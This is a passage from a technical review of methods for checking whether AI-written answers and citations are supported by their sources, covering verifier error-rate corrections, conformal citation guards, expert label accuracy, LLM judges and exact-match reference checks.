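Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from LLM judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

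It is tempting to apply the correction to ClimateGPT Faithful+, the retrained model. The verifier found support for 57% of its claims, so *m* is 0.43. With the error rates from Climate-FEVER,

*u* = (0.43 + 0.206 − 1) / (0.997 + 0.206 − 1) = −0.364/0.203 ≈ −1.8.

A share of −180% is impossible. A verifier that wrongly rejects 79.4% of supported claims would report an unsupported rate of at least 79.4%, even for a perfectly faithful model. The actual verifier reported 43% for ClimateGPT, so it must have accepted supported claims far more often in ClimateGPT's answers than in Climate-FEVER.

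The error rates from the policy answers instead give an impossibly high result, *u* ≈ 1.6, or 160%. That calculation also wrongly applies error rates for whole answers to a share of claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an LLM judge on customer transactions, warns about the same mismatch. In that test, the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23, and the correction gave an estimated true rate of zero or less.

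This problem also affects the results of Goo and colleagues, who attribute DeBERTa's high unsupported rate partly to its recall of 0.25 on SciFact. With that recall, DeBERTa would have flagged about 75% of the 300 citations even if all of them were sound, but it flagged 18%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would have flagged at least 54%, but it flagged 7%. Strict verifiers probably reject some sound citations here, but much less often than on SciFact.

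A verifier's error rates on one dataset don't carry over to another because they also depend on the claims, the evidence and the labels. Climate-FEVER's claims came from people who hadn't seen the Wikipedia sentences, and its annotators accepted loose matches. By contrast, a model that writes from a supplied passage often reuses its wording, which makes support easier to recognise.

The formula still gives a lower limit on the verifier's recall. If the verifier flags unsupported claims at least as often as supported ones, 1 − *r* can't be larger than *m*, so its recall must have been at least 57% on Faithful+'s claims and at least 72% on GPT-4o's.

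### Comparing two models

A comparison between models can survive an unreliable verifier if it makes the same errors on both. For models A and B, the formula then gives

*m*(A) − *m*(B) = (*s* + *r* − 1) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B)).

If a verifier has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap between them can't be larger than the true gap, because the factor multiplying the true gap is at most 1. The measured unsupported rate was 70% for ClimateGPT 7B and 43% for Faithful+. If the verifier's error rates were the same on both, retraining lowered the true unsupported rate by at least 27 percentage points.

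Faithful+ stays closer to the wording of its passages, which may make its supported claims easier for the verifier to detect. Part of the 27-point improvement could come from this bias. LettuceDetect also measured a large improvement, which is reassuring, but it may have the same bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that LLM judges can rank two models in the wrong order. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology exam questions, and two LLM judges marked the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' marks put it 11.5 to 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind. The judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma.

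A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. The method starts with the rate people find in a small sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. For example, suppose people find that 20% of a sample of claims are unsupported, while the judge flags 30% of the sample and 34% of all the claims. The estimate then rises from 20% by some fraction of the four-point difference. This fraction is smaller when the judge is worse, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

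Fiedler advises researchers to publish recall and specificity for each model they compare, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor. Thulke and colleagues could do this by having people label a few hundred claims from each version of ClimateGPT.

### A promise about what slips through

Users of an assistant may care less about the overall rate than about whether a warning appears beside each bad citation. Goo and colleagues built a guard for this purpose using conformal calibration, which sets a verifier's threshold from labelled examples. AttrScore gives each citation a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that support is more likely. The guard works as follows:

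1. People identify a set of *n* unsupported citations, and the verifier scores them.
2. The guard sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the *k*th as its threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
3. For each new citation at or below the threshold, the guard looks for another supplied passage that supports the claim. If it finds none, it flags the citation.

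With 25 unsupported citations and a target of catching 90%, *k* is (25 + 1) × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 26 positions before, between and after the 25 sorted scores, so the probability that it scores at or below the 24th is at least 24/26, or 92%. In Goo and colleagues' tests with sets of this size, the rule caught 92% of unsupported citations, compared with 85% for a rule without the "+ 1".

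The guarantee holds for any verifier, but a bad one will meet it by flagging many sound citations. It is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a lower catch rate. It covers only whether the cited paper supports the claim, so the guard can pass a citation to a paper whose conclusion is wrong.

The promise assumes that new unsupported citations resemble the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on questions about research papers, where each unsupported example paired an answer with an unrelated passage from the same paper. These examples were easy to spot, averaging a score of 0.20. They applied the same threshold to 71 SciFact pairs in which the evidence is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. These pairs averaged 0.50, and many of them scored above the threshold.

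| Promised catch rate | Caught among the easy cases | Caught among the SciFact cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

The 37% comes from only 71 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 48%, still far below the promised rate. Goo and colleagues consider these pairs close to the hardest the guard would have to check, so the catch rate in real use should fall between the rates in the two columns.

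Recalibrating the guard on the hard cases brings its catch rate back to 90%, but it then flags about 46% of all citations, more than most users would check by hand. With the original threshold, it flagged 3% to 6% of the citations from two AI research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2.

For a new system, Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations and recalibrating on those that turn out to be unsupported. Because this sample contains only citations the verifier flagged, it leaves out unsupported citations that were convincing enough to pass. A random sample would include them but require much more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones, or 500 to find 25.

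A climate assistant would probably make many errors that are hard to detect. For example, an answer that changes the IPCC's "likely" to "very likely" shares almost every word with its source, so a guard calibrated on unrelated passages would probably fail to flag it.

### How often experts are right

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with PhD-level specialists. Each specialist proposed research questions in a field where they had published, and AI tools wrote reports on those questions. The specialists then judged whether sentences from the reports were correct. Huang and colleagues had hidden 143 test sentences with known answers among them, and 120 of these test sentences contained a planted error.

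The specialists judged 61% of the test sentences correctly. Always answering "unsupported" would have scored 84%, so their main difficulty was noticing the planted errors. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound sentences they judged correctly, even though they knew that the task contained hidden tests.

The specialists became more accurate when they could compare their verdicts with those of an AI agent that gave evidence and reasons. In the first round, the agent alone was about 73% accurate, and the specialists reached 80% after seeing its arguments. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 91%. Some of this gain may come from their looking at the same sentences again.

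In the first round, the specialists kept 19 correct verdicts that the agent disputed and gave up four, so they were not just deferring to it. But they corrected none of their verdicts on the 16 sentences that both they and the agent had judged wrongly. People who audit an AI's verdicts can choose well between two arguments, but they are likely to miss errors that the AI has also missed.

The low figure of 61% does not apply to every human label, because these specialists had to check claims against a whole literature, which can take hours per claim. Comparing one sentence with one passage is much easier, and ClimateCheck's five annotators agreed well on that kind of task.

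Errors in human labels can also make a verifier seem less accurate than it is. Huang and colleagues' own verifier agreed with SciFact's labels 84.6% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 94.7%, because many of the labels were ambiguous or didn't match the evidence. This review could only raise the score, since they didn't recheck the cases where the verifier and the label agreed. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found wrong labels and ambiguous examples in several benchmarks for fact verifiers, corrected the wrong labels, and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate collection.

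Ratings of whole answers leave even more room for taste. The two experts who rated literature syntheses for Al Kalbani and colleagues disagreed about which tool was best. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the raters in CLINB favoured a style they had grown used to. Such ratings are still valuable for the comments that come with them. Al Kalbani and colleagues' reviewers noticed two mistakes that checking the citations would not have caught. One synthesis described a warm conveyor belt, which is a current of warm air, as bringing cooler air, and another used the abbreviation for one meteorological term to mean a different one.

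### LLM judges

An LLM judge can be fairly reliable on average but wrong about individual answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. The judge's average scores for five models broadly followed the human ratings. But its faithfulness and correctness scores for single sentences often diverged from people's, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to rule out weak models, but not to replace people. Their human ratings covered only 12 sentences per model, so even the agreement on averages is tentative.

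The reliability of an LLM judge can also vary by climate topic. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) compared an LLM judge's scores with experts' scores for reports on six topics. On five of them, including droughts, heatwaves and tropical cyclones, the scores differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. On atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, they differed by 1.9 points. The paper suggests that these reports depend more on maps and fine spatial detail, which experts weigh differently.

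Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness when violations are rare. Juhasz and colleagues tested four judges on 1,009 answers, 157 of which broke rules such as impartiality and faithfulness to sources.

| Judge | Violations caught | Flags that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 34% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 59% | 89% |
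| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 85% | 91% |

Llama 3.1 had the highest accuracy but missed half of the violations. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 84% accurate. Juhasz and colleagues chose Gemini because they considered a missed violation worse than a false alarm. A researcher estimating how common violations are might choose a different judge.

Language-model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, language models judged whether later research had answered a scientific question. The models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.6, but two human readers hardly agreed at all (0.17). The model judge agreed with one of those readers, an expert, about as well as the other reader did. The instructions did not specify how much evidence counts as an answer, so there was no firm standard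 for testing any judge. The models may agree because they learned from similar text and share the same tendencies.

What the judge knows can matter as much as which model it is, as CLINB's rerun without the link check showed.

### Links and exact matches

Programs that look up a reference or search for a quotation don't have to interpret meaning, so their results are easier to reproduce and anyone can check a disputed case. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used such a program to check the title, year, DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and other fields of AI-written reference entries. Exact comparison settled 94.1% of the fields, and an LLM judge decided the rest.

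A person who rechecked 521 of the judge's decisions agreed with 80.4% of them. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. For example, it rejected a preprint's DOI when the reference list had the published version's, which the person counted as a partial match. The models kept the same ranking when the researchers used only the exact comparisons, which is a good way to limit the effect of the judge's errors.

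These checks establish very little about meaning. Codex, for example, quoted accurately from Spanish plume articles that it had misclassified. A person also has to investigate the failures.

The form of the answer affects how much a program can check. Al Kalbani and colleagues could check a whole table of quotations with a script because each row named an article and a page. In the written syntheses, they had to find each quotation by hand. They suggest that researchers who want a synthesis from an AI tool also ask for such a table.

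### Choosing a method

| Method | What it establishes | What it misses | When to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link or reference check | The cited page or work exists | Whether it supports the claim; sources that block software | To find invented references, with a person checking the failures |
| Exact quotation match | The quoted words are in the source | Whether the quotation is relevant or in context | When the source text is complete and readable |
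| Strict verifier | The claims it accepts are probably supported | Many supported claims that need some inference | To find claims that need no further checking |
| Lenient verifier | The claims it flags deserve a look | Many unsupported claims on the right topic | For a first pass when false alarms are costly |
| Verifier corrected with human labels | An estimate of the true unsupported rate | Which individual claims are unsupported | When the labels come from the same system and task |
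| Conformal guard | A minimum average catch rate for unsupported citations | Failures harder than those used for calibration | After calibration on a random sample of the system's own citations |
| LLM judge | A rough ranking of models | Errors in single answers; faults it shares with the models it grades | To rule out weak models, after a comparison with people on the same topic |
| Expert label for one claim and one passage | Whether a careful reader finds support | Evidence outside the passage | To test a verifier, if several people agree under clear instructions |
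| Expert rating of a whole answer | Usefulness, insight and serious misunderstandings | Small additions and planted errors | For quality, with a separate check of individual claims |
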